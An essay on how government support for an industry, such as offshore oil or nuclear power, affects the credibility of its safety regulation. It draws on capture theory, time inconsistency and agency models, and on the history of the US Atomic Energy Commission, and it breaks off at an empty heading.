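# How Government Support for a Technology Affects the Credibility of Its Safety Rules

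## What makes a safety rule credible, and how can a government both support and restrict an industry?

Many governments help an industry grow and also try to limit the harm it does. They lease the seabed to oil companies and inspect the rigs, or pay for reactors and decide whether they may run. People who study regulation have argued for decades about whether the help weakens the limits. The same question now applies to artificial intelligence, since some governments pay for the computing power that trains AI models while writing safety rules for the same models.

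Offshore oil in the United States is a clear case. From 1982 to 2010 one agency in the Department of the Interior, the Minerals Management Service, sold companies leases to drill in federal waters, collected the government's income from the oil and gas, and oversaw drilling safety. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon, a rig leased by BP, exploded, and several million barrels of oil spilled into the Gulf of Mexico. About a month later, as Christopher Carrigan recounts in *Structured to Fail?*, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar began to break up the agency, saying it had "three distinct and conflicting missions". By October 2011 its work was split among three bodies, one for revenue, one for leasing and development, and one for enforcing the safety rules.

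Promotion is anything a state does to help an industry grow, such as leasing the seabed or providing grants, loans, tax relief, ownership, purchases or limits on liability. Restriction is any binding rule that limits an industry to prevent harm, and the enforcement of that rule. A state or agency that promotes and restricts the same industry has a dual role.

A safety rule is credible to the degree that firms, the public and other states expect the government to enforce it even when doing so would harm the government's own interests. That condition matters because almost any government will fine a small firm that nobody depends on. Enforcement is more doubtful when the government relies on royalties from a drilling rig or electricity from a reactor, and promoting an industry usually creates more such cases. Promotion might also make rules more credible, because a government that pays a firm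 can threaten to stop. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that advises governments on policy, warns that even the perception of bias can hurt a regulator's credibility.

### What each form of support puts at risk

How much a government has to lose from enforcing a rule depends on how it supported the industry.

| Form of promotion | What the government could lose by enforcing a strict rule |
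|---|---|
| Grants | The project it paid for, and the standing of the minister who chose it. The money itself has already gone. |
| Cheap loans and loan guarantees | Repayment, if the cost of the rule bankrupts the borrower. |
| Ownership | Dividends and the value of its shares. The state as owner also bears part of any fine. |
| Tax or royalty income | Revenue, for as long as the rule holds output down. |
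| Purchases | A supplier it depends on, or a low price. |
| Limits on liability | Little money. Strict findings may embarrass a government that vouched for the industry's safety. |

Limits on liability don't fit this pattern well. If the law caps what a firm must pay after an accident, the victims or the treasury bear the rest, and a treasury that expects to pay has a reason to want strict enforcement. The cap also weakens the firm's own incentive to be careful, so safety depends more on the rule.

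A government has a state stake, or direct financial interest, in a firm or industry when it owns shares in it, collects royalties from it, lends to it or relies on its tax revenue. Such stakes are common in industries where safety matters most. According to the OECD's *Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises* (2024), state-owned firms are often prevalent in energy, transport and telecommunications, even in countries that have few of them in other industries.

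The MMS's own budget gave it a reason to be strict with oil companies, while its duty to raise revenue for the government gave it a reason to be lenient. After the Gulf spill, many commentators said the agency had gone soft because industry fees covered part of its budget. But Carrigan and Poole (2015), in *Structuring Regulators*, point out that those fees came from leases that were not yet producing oil, so the agency stood to collect more each time it refused a company clearance to produce. The government's total income, however, depended largely on how much oil and gas came up. Jaffe and Olinger (2010), reporters at the Denver Post, described an agency that approved the same permits that generated the revenue it collected. Calling this a "conflict" does not show which incentive was stronger.

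### One agency, one minister, one government

A dual role can exist at three levels. At the lowest, a single agency does both jobs, as the MMS did. The US Atomic Energy Commission also promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it in 1974. Carrigan calls an agency that regulates and also has important non-regulatory tasks a multiple-purpose regulator. A state company can be in the same position. BusinessWorld, a Philippine newspaper, reported that the OECD had called for a review of state-run firms in the Philippines because their regulatory and commercial functions overlapped.

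At the middle level, two agencies report to one minister. When the Fukushima Daiichi plant melted down in 2011, Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. The American reform of offshore drilling reached the same level. Salazar removed the conflict from the agency by splitting leasing and safety into separate bureaus, but both stayed in the Department of the Interior, so the secretary was still responsible for both.

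At the highest level, the regulator is independent, but the government that appointed it still promotes the industry through other bodies. Independence usually rests on legal protections. Carrigan and Poole list several, including fixed terms for board members, a ban on dismissing them without good cause, and a budget that does not depend on yearly appropriations. Lawmakers sometimes want this arrangement to guard against changing their own minds later. But they can still rewrite the statute, and the treasury still has a stake in the industry.

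Structural separation means placing promotion and restriction in different bodies with different heads, budgets and duties. Article 8 of the *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety* requires each member state to ensure "an effective separation" between the functions of the regulator and those of any body that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The article does not define "effective" or expressly forbid putting both bodies under one minister.

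No reform can remove the dual role from government altogether. Carrigan and Poole observe that nearly every ministry has some mandate that competes with its regulatory work, and that the number of competing missions falls from ministry to agency to division. Separating the two roles moves the conflict up to a level where fewer officials face it, and those who do are politicians. The value of this depends on whether a minister or a parliament will settle the conflict more openly than an agency would.

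Legal independence is also a weak guide to how independently an agency acts. The OECD distinguishes the independence granted by law from the independence an agency shows in its decisions and behaviour, and it found little improvement in regulators' independence between 2018 and 2023. A single appointment can sharply change enforcement. After President Reagan named a pro-industry general counsel to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in 1981, the commission's lawsuits fell almost at once, and they rose just as abruptly when the counsel left.

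### Who has to believe a rule, and how to measure it

Firms won't spend money to comply with a rule before an inspection unless they find the rule credible. People rely partly on safety rules when deciding whether to accept a nearby reactor or take a new medicine. Credibility also matters to other states, because accidents cross borders and a state that doubts its neighbour's enforcement has less reason to burden its own firms. Under the nuclear convention, each member reports on the measures it has taken, and the other members review the reports at meetings no more than three years apart.

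Nobody can observe an expectation directly, so researchers use substitutes, and each has a weakness.

- The strictness of the written rule is the easiest to compare across countries, and the least informative about what happens when enforcement is expensive.
- Counts of inspections and penalties come closer to enforcement. A low count of penalties may mean that inspectors are lenient or that firms comply.
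- Delays and waivers show a government choosing between a rule and its cost. The law professor Honigsberg (2011), in *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster*, writes that the MMS granted hundreds of exemptions from its own regulations. Some waivers have good technical reasons, so the count alone does not settle much.
- Firms' behaviour, such as spending on safety before anyone demands it, reflects what firms expect. They may also be responding to insurers, courts or customers.
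- Public trust is something that surveys can measure, but people may trust a weak regulator or distrust a good one.

The credibility of a safety regulator is harder to judge than that of a central bank. Researchers can check whether a central bank lends to its own government, which shows how independent it is in practice, whatever the law says, and they can compare the result with inflation. Safety regulation has no comparable measure of outcomes, because the accidents that matter most are rare and a long period without one may be due to luck.

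### Capture, and how it differs from obeying the law

Critics of a dual role often allege regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated industry at the public's expense because of the industry's influence. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, set a demanding standard of proof. Anyone alleging capture should state what the public interest required, in a form that evidence could contradict, then show that policy shifted away from it and toward the industry. They should also show that the industry intended the shift and acted in a way that plausibly caused it. Evidence that the industry benefited or had a motive is not enough. Carpenter and Moss concede that requiring evidence of intent may miss some real cases, but they think false diagnoses are now much more common.

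Capture also comes in degrees. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter distinguish weak capture from strong. If a regulation has benefits B and costs K, and industry influence takes away a further C, its net benefit is B − K − C. Capture is weak while this stays above the minimum that makes the rule worth having, and strong once it drops below. Abolishing the rule or replacing it outright makes sense only for strong capture, which they suspect is rare.

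Some agencies favour an industry because the law tells them to. If a legislature orders an agency to expand drilling, officials who do so are doing their job, even if the result looks the same as capture to a rig crew. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests using the statutes themselves to define the public interest, so that capture means bending policy away from what the statute intended. By that test, much of the MMS's conduct looks less like capture. The blog post *Why Agencies Fail* argues that the agency did exactly what members of Congress from the Gulf region expected when it sped up BP's permit. Moss and Carpenter, summarising Carrigan's research, likewise attribute part of the agency's pro-industry leaning to voters and to the legislators who gave it conflicting goals.

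Limits on lobbying or on officials' later jobs in industry may help against capture, but they do nothing about a statute that orders an agency to promote an industry. The two problems can be hard to separate, however. An industry can lobby for such a statute, and Carpenter and Moss count that as capture too if it meets their standard. A president can also push an agency toward industry for ideological reasons, as many observers thought Reagan did with the Environmental Protection Agency. Bagley (2010), in *Protecting the Public Interest*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, uses that example to show how hard it is to tell capture from politics.

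At the hearing recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Protecting the Public Interest* (2011), Bagley, a law professor, called capture "neither easily identifiable nor readily falsifiable". Proving it requires knowing whether the agency would have done its duty more zealously without the industry's pressure, which usually nobody can know. Yet the chairman, Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, treated capture of both the MMS and the Securities and Exchange Commission as established fact. Scholars have been careless too, repeatedly citing an 1892 letter as evidence of capture. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the federal railroad commission, since the commission would come to see things the railroads' way. As Carpenter and Moss note, the letter contains a prediction by one man with a stake in the matter, and no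 evidence of what the commission did.

Scholars have disagreed about whether the oil industry captured the MMS. Government inspectors had found that some MMS employees accepted gifts from oil companies and had sexual relationships with people in the industry, and Bagley thought these reports strongly suggested capture. Carrigan replied, according to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), that most of the misconduct took place in the revenue unit, which was separate from the safety offices in location and function. This weakens the scandals as evidence about safety regulation, but it does not explain the exemptions that Honigsberg counts. Carrigan also argued that congressional oversight would probably have caught any damage that revenue collection did to regulation, and that Congress had for years focused mainly on revenue. This argument seems weaker,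 because one would expect Congress to focus on revenue and neglect safety if the dual role did its damage above the agency, at the top of the government.

### Why weak rules do not prove that support weakened them

States tend to support industries they consider vital, and they may go easy on vital industries whether or not they support them. Closing a power station cuts electricity to homes whether the state or a private company owns it. An earlier edition of the OECD guidelines says that state firms cluster in sectors whose performance is "of great importance to broad segments of the population". If a researcher found that regulators forgave state-owned utilities more often than private toymakers, the difference might be due entirely to the importance of electricity, not to state ownership.

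A safety rule can also lead to support, as when a government imposes an expensive standard and then offers grants to help firms meet it. Danger may lead to both. If private insurers will not cover a hazardous technology, the state may limit liability for it and also regulate it heavily. In either case, generous support would go with strict rules, so a comparison across industries could hide harm from the support.

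The choice of cases adds a further bias. An agency's dual role of promoting and regulating an industry usually draws attention after a disaster, and the best-known examples are the Gulf spill and Fukushima. Agencies that do both for decades without an accident seldom receive attention. Officials under pressure also have a reason to blame an agency's structure, because they can change it quickly. Salazar moved to dissolve the MMS about a month after the Gulf spill began. Carrigan notes that such reforms show that policymakers believed structure was at fault, or at least that reorganising was a workable answer to public anger.

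Better comparisons look at the same industry under different levels of government support, such as in countries where the state does and does not own it, or in one country before and after the state sells its shares. A sale may coincide with a new regulator, a new statute or a new party in power, any of which could also change enforcement. The comparison is most useful when something unrelated to safety, such as a budget crisis, forced the government to sell.

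## Why might support weaken a safety rule, and why might it strengthen one?

Economists have described several ways support for an industry could weaken its safety rules, and others in which it could strengthen them. An example with invented numbers helps explain most of these effects.

### A defective plant and a state loan

Suppose inspectors find a defect in a chemical plant. Running the plant would cause 30 million in expected harm to its neighbours, and closing it would cost the firm 20 million. A neutral regulator, who counts every loss equally whoever bears it, closes the plant. The firm could have prevented the defect for 5 million. If it expects the regulator to close defective plants, it spends the 5 million to avoid losing 20 million, so the plant stays safe and the regulator never has to close it.

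Now suppose the state has lent the firm money and closure would make the firm default. A neutral regulator would ignore the default, which only shifts part of the 20 million from the firm to taxpayers. But the minister in charge approved the loan and counts a default as an extra loss of 15 million. For the minister, closure now costs 35 million, more than the 30 million in harm, so the plant stays open. The firm foresees this and skips the 5 million precaution that the rule requires.

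Society now bears 30 million in expected harm to save 5 million, a net loss of 25 million. Closing the defective plant would have cost 20 million, so the minister's choice to leave it open accounts for only 10 million of that loss. The other 15 million comes from the firm's decision to let the defect develop, which a researcher would miss by studying only what officials did after a violation.

A small state stake may not change whether a safety rule is enforced. If the minister put the cost of a default at 9 million, closure would cost 29 million in total and the plant would still close. If the minister put it above 10 million, the plant would stay open. A firm near that threshold therefore has a reason to borrow more from the state.

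### Promises that stop being worth keeping

Before the firm built the plant, the minister could honestly have promised to close it if it became dangerous. That was the best policy at the time because it would have led the firm to take the precaution. Once the defect exists, the minister does worse by keeping the promise than by breaking it. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that a policy that was best when promised is no longer best when it must be carried out.

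The idea comes from Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Their simplest example is a flood plain. It would be best if nobody built there, but once houses are there, protecting them is worth the cost of dams. The government can announce that it will build no dams, but people who understand this will build houses anyway, because they know the government will then protect them.

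Their general argument has two periods. The government chooses policies π₁ and π₂, private people make decisions x₁ and x₂, and S measures how well society does. People make the decision x₁ partly by guessing π₂. A government that waits until the second period to choose π₂ sets this sum to zero:

∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂)

A government that could bind itself at the start would add another term before setting the sum to zero:

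(∂x₁/∂π₂) [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)]

This is the effect of the expected later policy on the earlier private decision, multiplied by that decision's value to society. In the plant example, it is the value of the precaution a firm takes because it expects closure. The firm has already decided by the second period, so a government choosing then has no reason to count that value.

This argument doesn't require anyone to be biased. Kydland and Prescott write that the trouble with discretion is not that policymakers are "stupid or evil". Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that the problem arises even in a society of identical households with no conflicting interests. The problem can also arise without state support. If the plant supplied a city's electricity and closing it cost 35 million, a neutral regulator would leave it open, and the firm, expecting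 this, would skip the precaution.

Kydland and Prescott recommend simple rules, so that everyone can see when a government departs from them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change. For example, they suggest that Congress could pass monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. They allow an exception for emergencies. That exception is large in safety regulation, because a minister who has to close a major plant can usually call the situation an emergency. Money and Banking's primer *Time Consistency* extends the argument to the rules that keep banks sound.

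State funding creates a similar problem. Tirole (1993), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, describes a state enterprise whose project runs over budget. Because the money already spent can't be recovered, the government may find it worthwhile to finish a project it wishes it had never started. Managers who expect this have less reason to control costs. Tirole's solution is to let a finance ministry take over when the firm needs to borrow heavily. That ministry cares about the budget and ignores the project's wider benefits, so it will cancel projects that a spending ministry would finish, and managers work harder to avoid a takeover. This works only if the prime minister does not overrule the finance ministry. It also may not carry over to safety, because a finance ministry that expects repayment of a loan has a strong reason to keep a defective plant running for its revenue.

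### Officials with two jobs

Time inconsistency applies mainly to big decisions, such as whether to close a plant. Routine inspections cost the government little, but its dual role of promoting and regulating a technology could still weaken them by drawing officials' attention elsewhere.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, begin with teachers. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, they may drill pupils for the test and neglect curiosity and writing. In the paper's model, an employee divides effort among several tasks, and the employer can reward only what it can measure. If the employer can measure task 1 but not task 2, the best reward for task 1 is proportional to

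B₁ − B₂ (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on tasks 1 and 2. C₂₂ is how quickly extra effort on task 2 becomes more burdensome. C₁₂ is positive when effort on one task makes the other more burdensome, as when both compete for the same hours. In that case, the employer should reward the measurable task less than its own value would justify. If the unmeasured task is essential and the two tasks compete fully for the employee's attention, a fixed wage with no bonus is best.

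The Minerals Management Service could measure its leasing and royalty revenue every year, but good safety work had no visible result. Officials whose superiors praised them for revenue might have come to focus on it even without pressure from oil companies. Holmstrom and Milgrom also show that an employer with two similar workers should give one the tasks that are easiest to measure and the other those that are hardest to measure. This favours separating promotion from safety in government, but it assumes that the employer can divide tasks freely, and some tasks are hard to separate.

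Civil servants, unlike the teachers in the earlier example, rarely earn bonuses. Tirole, drawing on joint work with Mathias Dewatripont, argues that officials are motivated largely by their reputation with future employers or voters. In one version of the model, an official's result equals ability times effort. If nobody expects the official to work on safety, observers learn little about ability from safety results, so promotions do not depend on them and it is rational to neglect safety. If everyone expects effort, observers can judge ability from the results, so the official works hard. Either situation can persist. An agency can also balance two missions, but in one of Tirole's examples a slight personal preference for one task is enough to destroy the balance.

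Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1998), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, conclude that multiple missions weaken officials' incentives, especially when outsiders cannot tell which mission an agency is pursuing. Their argument does not determine whether officials would neglect safety or promotion of the technology. After a disaster, when legislators and newspapers follow inspections closely, officials might neglect promotion.

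Dewatripont and Tirole had another reason to separate conflicting tasks. Tirole explains that officials who each argue for one interest produce better information about both sides of a decision. A promotion agency would look for evidence that a plant is valuable, a safety agency would look for evidence that it is dangerous, and a minister could hear both. Balmaceda (2011), in *Job Design and Incentives*, contrasts separating conflicting tasks with grouping tasks by how well an employer can measure them.

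### Capture and the value of silence

Stigler (1971), in *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, treated regulation as something an industry obtains from politicians in return for votes and money. A few firms with much to gain can organise to get it, while each consumer loses too little to organise against it. In his account, the state can give an industry subsidies, protection from new competitors and control over prices. Weak safety rules could be another such favour. If so, the industry's political organisation would explain both the support and the weak rules, and neither would have caused the other.

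Peltzman (1976) argued in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* that an industry gets only part of what it wants from regulation. In the model, a politician sets a price to gain as much political support as possible. A higher price pleases producers and angers consumers, so the politician stops short of the price that would maximise profits. If safety works the same way, rules should tighten when the public pays attention. A subsidy might also let a politician impose a stricter rule without losing the industry's support.

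Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole tried to explain how officials could get away with favouring firms. In their theory, officials know things that their political superiors do not, and they can help a firm by concealing them. An interest group has the most influence when it gains from officials' silence. Tirole gives the example of a polluting project that Congress will approve only if an agency shows it to be profitable. Environmentalists gain if the agency hides evidence that the project is profitable. If the project would reduce pollution, they have no reason to want that evidence hidden. By the same reasoning, firms have the advantage in safety inspections, because they save money when an inspector keeps quiet about a defect.

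One solution is to limit officials' discretion and rely on fixed rules, which makes their silence less valuable. But the government then ignores much of what its officials know.

Laffont and Martimort (1999), in *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, analysed splitting regulators to limit capture. If officials always served the public, a single regulator with all the information would do at least as well as two. But if officials might take favours, dividing the information lets each conceal only part of it. Each then has less to offer the firm, so the government can prevent collusion more cheaply. The benefit would disappear if the two regulators colluded with each other. Unlike the argument for separation based on competing tasks, this one applies even if both regulators have the same duty.

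The capture and time-inconsistency theories also lead to conflicting advice about long-term commitments. Kydland and Prescott want governments to bind themselves. Tirole points out that a captured government can use a long-term contract to protect its friends after it leaves office, whereas short-term commitments let the next government undo this. A rule that is hard to change is therefore useful only if the government that wrote it was not serving the industry.

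### Support that the firm can lose

Suppose the plant keeps its loan and also receives 25 million of support that stops automatically if inspectors find a violation. The minister still would not close a defective plant, but a firm that skips the 5 million precaution now risks losing the 25 million. It therefore takes the precaution, making the plant safe again, as long as it thinks inspectors have more than a one-in-five chance of finding the defect.

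Suppose instead that the minister decides whether to withdraw the support, and that without it the firm would default but the plant would keep running. Once the defect exists, withdrawing the support would not make the neighbours safer, and it would cause the default that the minister weighs at 15 million. So the minister keeps paying. The firm expects this and skips the precaution, as before.

This result assumes that the minister does not care much about the 25 million saved, perhaps because unspent money returns to the treasury. A minister who valued the saving at more than 15 million would withdraw the support willingly, so the threat would be credible even without an automatic rule. Tirole's finance ministry might help, since it would take the saving into account.

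An automatic rule also shifts pressure onto the inspector. With only the loan, the plant stays open either way, so the firm gains nothing by hiding the defect. If support is conditional, the firm gains 25 million by hiding it. Conditional support therefore gives the firm a reason to corrupt or mislead whoever certifies compliance, as well as a reason to comply, so it needs a stronger inspectorate than ordinary support does.

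### Consent and information

Support can also help a government pass a rule. Suppose a new standard would prevent 12 million in harm and cost firms 8 million. Society would gain 4 million, but the firms could lobby hard enough to block it. A grant of 8 million would remove their reason to object. The United States did something similar in 1990, when it capped sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants and gave existing plants most of the permits for free.

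Firms may learn to delay safety upgrades if they expect the state to pay for them, just as people build on flood plains when they expect dams. State funding probably works best when firms believe the state will pay only once.

Public ownership may also give a government more precise information about a firm's costs than outside regulation would, according to work by Schmidt and by Shapiro and Willig that Tirole summarises. This could matter when a firm says that a repair would ruin it. An outside regulator may have to accept the claim or risk ruining the firm, while an owner can check the accounts. But Shapiro and Willig also allow for governments that pursue their own ends, and the public may be safer if officials in such a government know less.

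Ownership also lets the state direct a firm toward goals that no contract could specify in advance. Laffont and Tirole treat this as a drawback, because managers invest less when they expect the state to redirect their assets. But it could be an advantage for safety if the state cares enough about safety to use this power.

### Tasks that depend on each other

The case for having one agency both promote and restrict a technology is strongest when the two jobs require the same knowledge. Carrigan argues that tasks can require close coordination even when their goals conflict. In offshore drilling, for example, officials who decide where to lease and officials who judge whether a well is safe both need to understand the same seabed.

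In Carrigan's (2017) formal argument, a politician who wants two goals met compares the expected payoffs of one agency and two. Combining the goals in one agency leaves officials unsure which comes first (goal ambiguity), while separating them makes coordination harder. In a very simplified version, if ambiguity lowers the payoff by 6 million and lost coordination lowers it by 10 million, one agency is better, even though its officials would perform each task less well than specialists. Carrigan therefore concludes that combining competing missions is sometimes better than separating them, although Carrigan's statistics show that agencies that combine them perform worse on average.

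In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, C₁₂ is negative if effort on one task makes the other easier. Rewarding the measurable task then also helps the one that nobody can measure. Much of the disagreement over whether to separate or combine agencies is therefore about whether two particular tasks compete or help each other.

After the 2008 financial crisis, for example, the US Congress debated whether the Federal Reserve (the Fed) should keep supervising banks while setting monetary policy. The Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, and a former chairman, Paul Volcker, stressed that its expertise suited it to overseeing large banks, and supporters added that supervision gave it data for monetary policy. Critics replied that it might set monetary policy to protect struggling banks and hide its own supervisory failures. Congress left bank supervision with the Fed but moved consumer protection to a new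 bureau that had its own head, though it was formally part of the Fed.

Separating groups within one agency is only a partial solution. Carrigan notes that it can reduce confusion about priorities but also make it harder for the groups to work together. Splitting them into different agencies has further drawbacks. In *Beyond Agency Core Mission*, Lee accepts that an agency with one narrow mission is easier to run, but argues that such agencies must spend more effort coordinating with one another, may duplicate work, and can leave some areas unregulated.

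### How cases could tell these theories apart

The theories have different implications for where rules should be weak and for what should happen when a government splits an agency.

| Mechanism | Where to expect weak rules | Expected effect of splitting the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Time inconsistency | Where enforcement would cost the government most, including vital industries it does not support | Little, if the same minister can still prevent a closure |
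| Competing tasks | In routine inspections, when promotion is easier to measure than safety | Better inspections, even under the same minister |
| Capture | Where firms are well organised and gain from officials' silence, with or without state support | Some improvement, if the new bodies do not collude |
| Leverage | Where support has no safety conditions, or officials have waived them before | Little, unless the split changes who can withdraw the money |
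| Coordination | Where separate agencies fail to share what they know | Worse oversight, at least where the tasks overlap |

Small violations can help show why an official fails to enforce a safety rule. An official who lets a large plant run with a serious defect may be responding to the cost of closing it, inattention or the industry's influence. If the same official also doesn't require cheap repairs at minor plants, the cost of enforcement cannot be the main reason. If enforcement is strict until a large loan is at risk, time inconsistency is more likely.

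The timing of any improvement can also help identify the cause. If the problem is that one agency both promotes and regulates the industry, inspections should improve soon after those tasks are split, even if the government keeps its loans and shares. If the problem is the government's financial stake, the split should change little, and enforcement should tighten after the government sells its shares or recovers its loans. If enforcement stays lenient after both changes, the likelier causes are the industry's importance or its political influence. These are hard to distinguish because an industry that supplies a country's electricity is usually both important and influential.

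## Did promoting nuclear power weaken reactor safety in the United States and Japan?

Nuclear power is a test of these theories because both the United States and Japan took safety regulation away from the officials who promoted the industry. The United States did this in steps between 1961 and 1975, while Japan did it all at once in 2012, after the Fukushima accident. Both governments continued to promote nuclear power afterwards.

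### Two jobs for one commission

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, and for years its main work was building nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allowed private companies to own reactors and required the AEC both to encourage those companies and to protect the public from radiation. Walker (2000), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946-1999*, calls the AEC's duties "in many respects inseparable and incompatible". Walker was the official historian of the agency that later took over the AEC's safety work.

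The United States hurried to build reactors because of the Cold War. Forecasts in the early 1950s showed no immediate need for nuclear electricity, but officials feared that the Soviet Union or Britain would develop it first. The AEC offered to do research for companies in its own laboratories, subsidize their research, and waive its usual charge for the use of government fuel for seven years. Most companies still hesitated, because the first plants would clearly cost more than coal plants. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, through which Congress oversaw the AEC, complained of slow progress. In 1956 Congress narrowly defeated a bill that would have required the AEC to build six reactors itself.

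Commissioners under this pressure saw strict rules as a danger to the whole programme. In 1955, Commissioner Willard Libby worried that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation". The AEC also let companies start building before they had solved every safety problem. To get a construction permit, a company had to give "reasonable assurance" that it could run the plant safely, and it had to satisfy the AEC fully only when it wanted to load fuel. The AEC had a technical reason for this, since nobody yet had the experience to write general standards. But by the time it decided whether to allow fuel loading, the company had already paid to build the plant.

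An early case shows how the AEC weighed the two duties. In January 1956 a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a breeder reactor, which makes more nuclear fuel than it consumes, on Lake Erie within thirty miles of Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside experts, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, concluded that nobody knew enough to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. While the staff were still reviewing the application, the AEC's chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to a congressional committee that he planned to attend the groundbreaking.

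The AEC refused to give the governor of Michigan the experts' report, and in August the commissioners voted three to one to grant a "conditional" permit. Harold Vance, who voted in favor, admitted that they would not ordinarily do this, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program". Ten years later a loose piece of metal blocked the coolant in that reactor and some of its fuel melted, although hardly any radioactivity escaped.

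According to Walker, the commissioners thought growth was more urgent than safety, though he does not think they cared less about safety. They found it easier to assume that scientists would eventually solve the safety problems than that companies would build reactors. This fits the theory of competing tasks better than the theory of capture, because the utilities had little need to press the AEC, which was more eager for reactors than they were.

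### Limiting what an accident could cost the industry

The government's most valuable support may have been insurance. Private insurers offered up to $60 million of cover for each reactor, more than any other American industry could get, but a severe accident could cause far more damage than that. The head of Consolidated Edison said the company would not load fuel at its Indian Point plant near New York City until the government dealt with the problem. A General Electric executive told Congress in 1957 that the company would stop work on a plant already under construction if the problem was not solved.

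Congress responded that August with the Price-Anderson Act, which committed the government to cover up to $500 million per accident beyond private insurance and limited the industry's liability to the combined sum. Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million figure rather arbitrarily, to avoid an unlimited government commitment. If an accident had then done $2 billion of damage, insurers would have paid $60 million and the government $500 million, leaving victims with $1.44 billion in losses unless Congress voted them more. The prospect of losing a reactor gave its owner a strong reason to be careful, but the owner would have paid almost nothing for damage to anyone else.

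Walker says the Act was largely meant to promote nuclear power, though in effect it was a regulatory measure, since it guaranteed victims some compensation. It also made regulation stricter through three reforms that Anderson, angry about the Lake Erie permit, added to the bill. They gave the expert committee a basis in law, made the AEC publish its reports on licence applications, and required a public hearing on every reactor. The AEC disliked all three but muted its objections because it wanted the insurance. The insurance worked like the grant in the previous section that persuades firms to accept a new standard, except that here the regulator was the one persuaded.

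Congress has renewed the Act several times. It later replaced most of the government's share with a fund that every reactor owner must pay into after an accident at any plant. Owners therefore have a financial reason to want their competitors to be careful.

### Separation by degrees

Anderson's staff also considered whether Congress should assign promotion and safety to separate agencies. They advised against it for the time being, mainly because they doubted that an agency that only regulated could recruit enough qualified people. This early version of the coordination argument was probably fair in the 1950s, when nearly all American reactor experts worked for the AEC or its contractors.

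The AEC then separated promotion from regulation internally. According to Buck's *A History of the Atomic Energy Commission*, the commissioners took the regulatory staff out of the general manager's office in 1961 and put them under a director of regulation, who reported directly to the commissioners. In 1963 they moved the staff from headquarters in Germantown, Maryland, to offices in Bethesda.

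Promotion and safety were still linked in two ways. The same five commissioners made the final decisions on both, and the division that developed new reactors, not the regulators, controlled research on whether safety equipment worked. Milton Shaw, the engineer who ran that division, mainly wanted to build a successful breeder reactor.

Shaw's division spent safety money on other things. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019), a chapter written while the AEC still existed and strongly sympathetic to its critics, cites figures that the reporter Robert Gillette published in *Science*. From 1965 to 1968, the AEC diverted or failed to spend $12 million, or 8.5 percent, of what Congress had provided for reactor safety research. Much of what it spent on safety went to future breeder reactors rather than the ordinary ones that utilities were ordering. Walker,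 who is much kinder to the AEC, agrees that it moved money from safety research on ordinary reactors to the breeder, over the objections of the expert committee and its own regulators.

The regulators were also short of staff. Utilities bought four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent while its licensing and inspection work grew by about 600 percent. Designers were also planning reactors of 1,000 megawatts when the industry had experience only with reactors of 200 megawatts or less. Any regulator might have struggled with such a boom, so the shortage is weak evidence that combining promotion with regulation harmed safety. The diversion of research money is better evidence, because the officials who moved it were responsible for both programmes and chose between them.

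### The dispute over emergency cooling

Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops because its radioactive material continues to decay. If a large pipe broke and the cooling water escaped, the metal tubes around the fuel would overheat and rupture, and the core would melt, unless an emergency system flooded it within about a minute. For years the AEC had counted on the containment building, the heavy shell around the reactor, to keep radioactivity in even if the core melted. In 1967 a task force concluded that a molten core in a large reactor might break through the building. Public safety now depended on preventing a meltdown with the emergency cooling system, which engineers had designed almost entirely from simplified computer calculations.

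In late 1970 and early 1971, engineers at the AEC's test station in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long. They heated the core electrically, let its cooling water escape through a break, and injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water away from the core, and about 90 percent of it ran out through the break. A real core was 144 inches long and the model's pipes were arranged differently, so the tests did not prove that a real system would fail. But the results differed from what computer programs had predicted, and the AEC was relying on such programs when it judged real reactors safe.

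The test results came at a bad time for the AEC. Utilities facing power shortages wanted faster licences, and the chairman, Glenn Seaborg, was asking President Nixon to support the breeder reactor. The AEC kept the tests from the public and, for a while, from the Joint Committee. But Seaborg was worried about the danger as well as the embarrassment, and for the first time he asked the White House budget office for more money to study the safety of ordinary reactors.

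In June 1971, a few weeks after asking a task force to study the problem, the AEC issued "interim acceptance criteria" that limited how hot the fuel could get in an accident. Accounts differ on how strict these were. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* reports that every reactor already running or awaiting a licence could meet them. Walker writes that some utilities would have to lower their plants' peak temperatures, and therefore their power output.

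That same month the AEC cancelled experiments at its Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee. Fuel rods there had begun to swell and burst at temperatures hundreds of degrees below the new limit. Oak Ridge's director of nuclear safety research, William Cottrell, protested that "no one really knows what will happen in a reactor core" after such an accident.

### What happened to staff who disagreed

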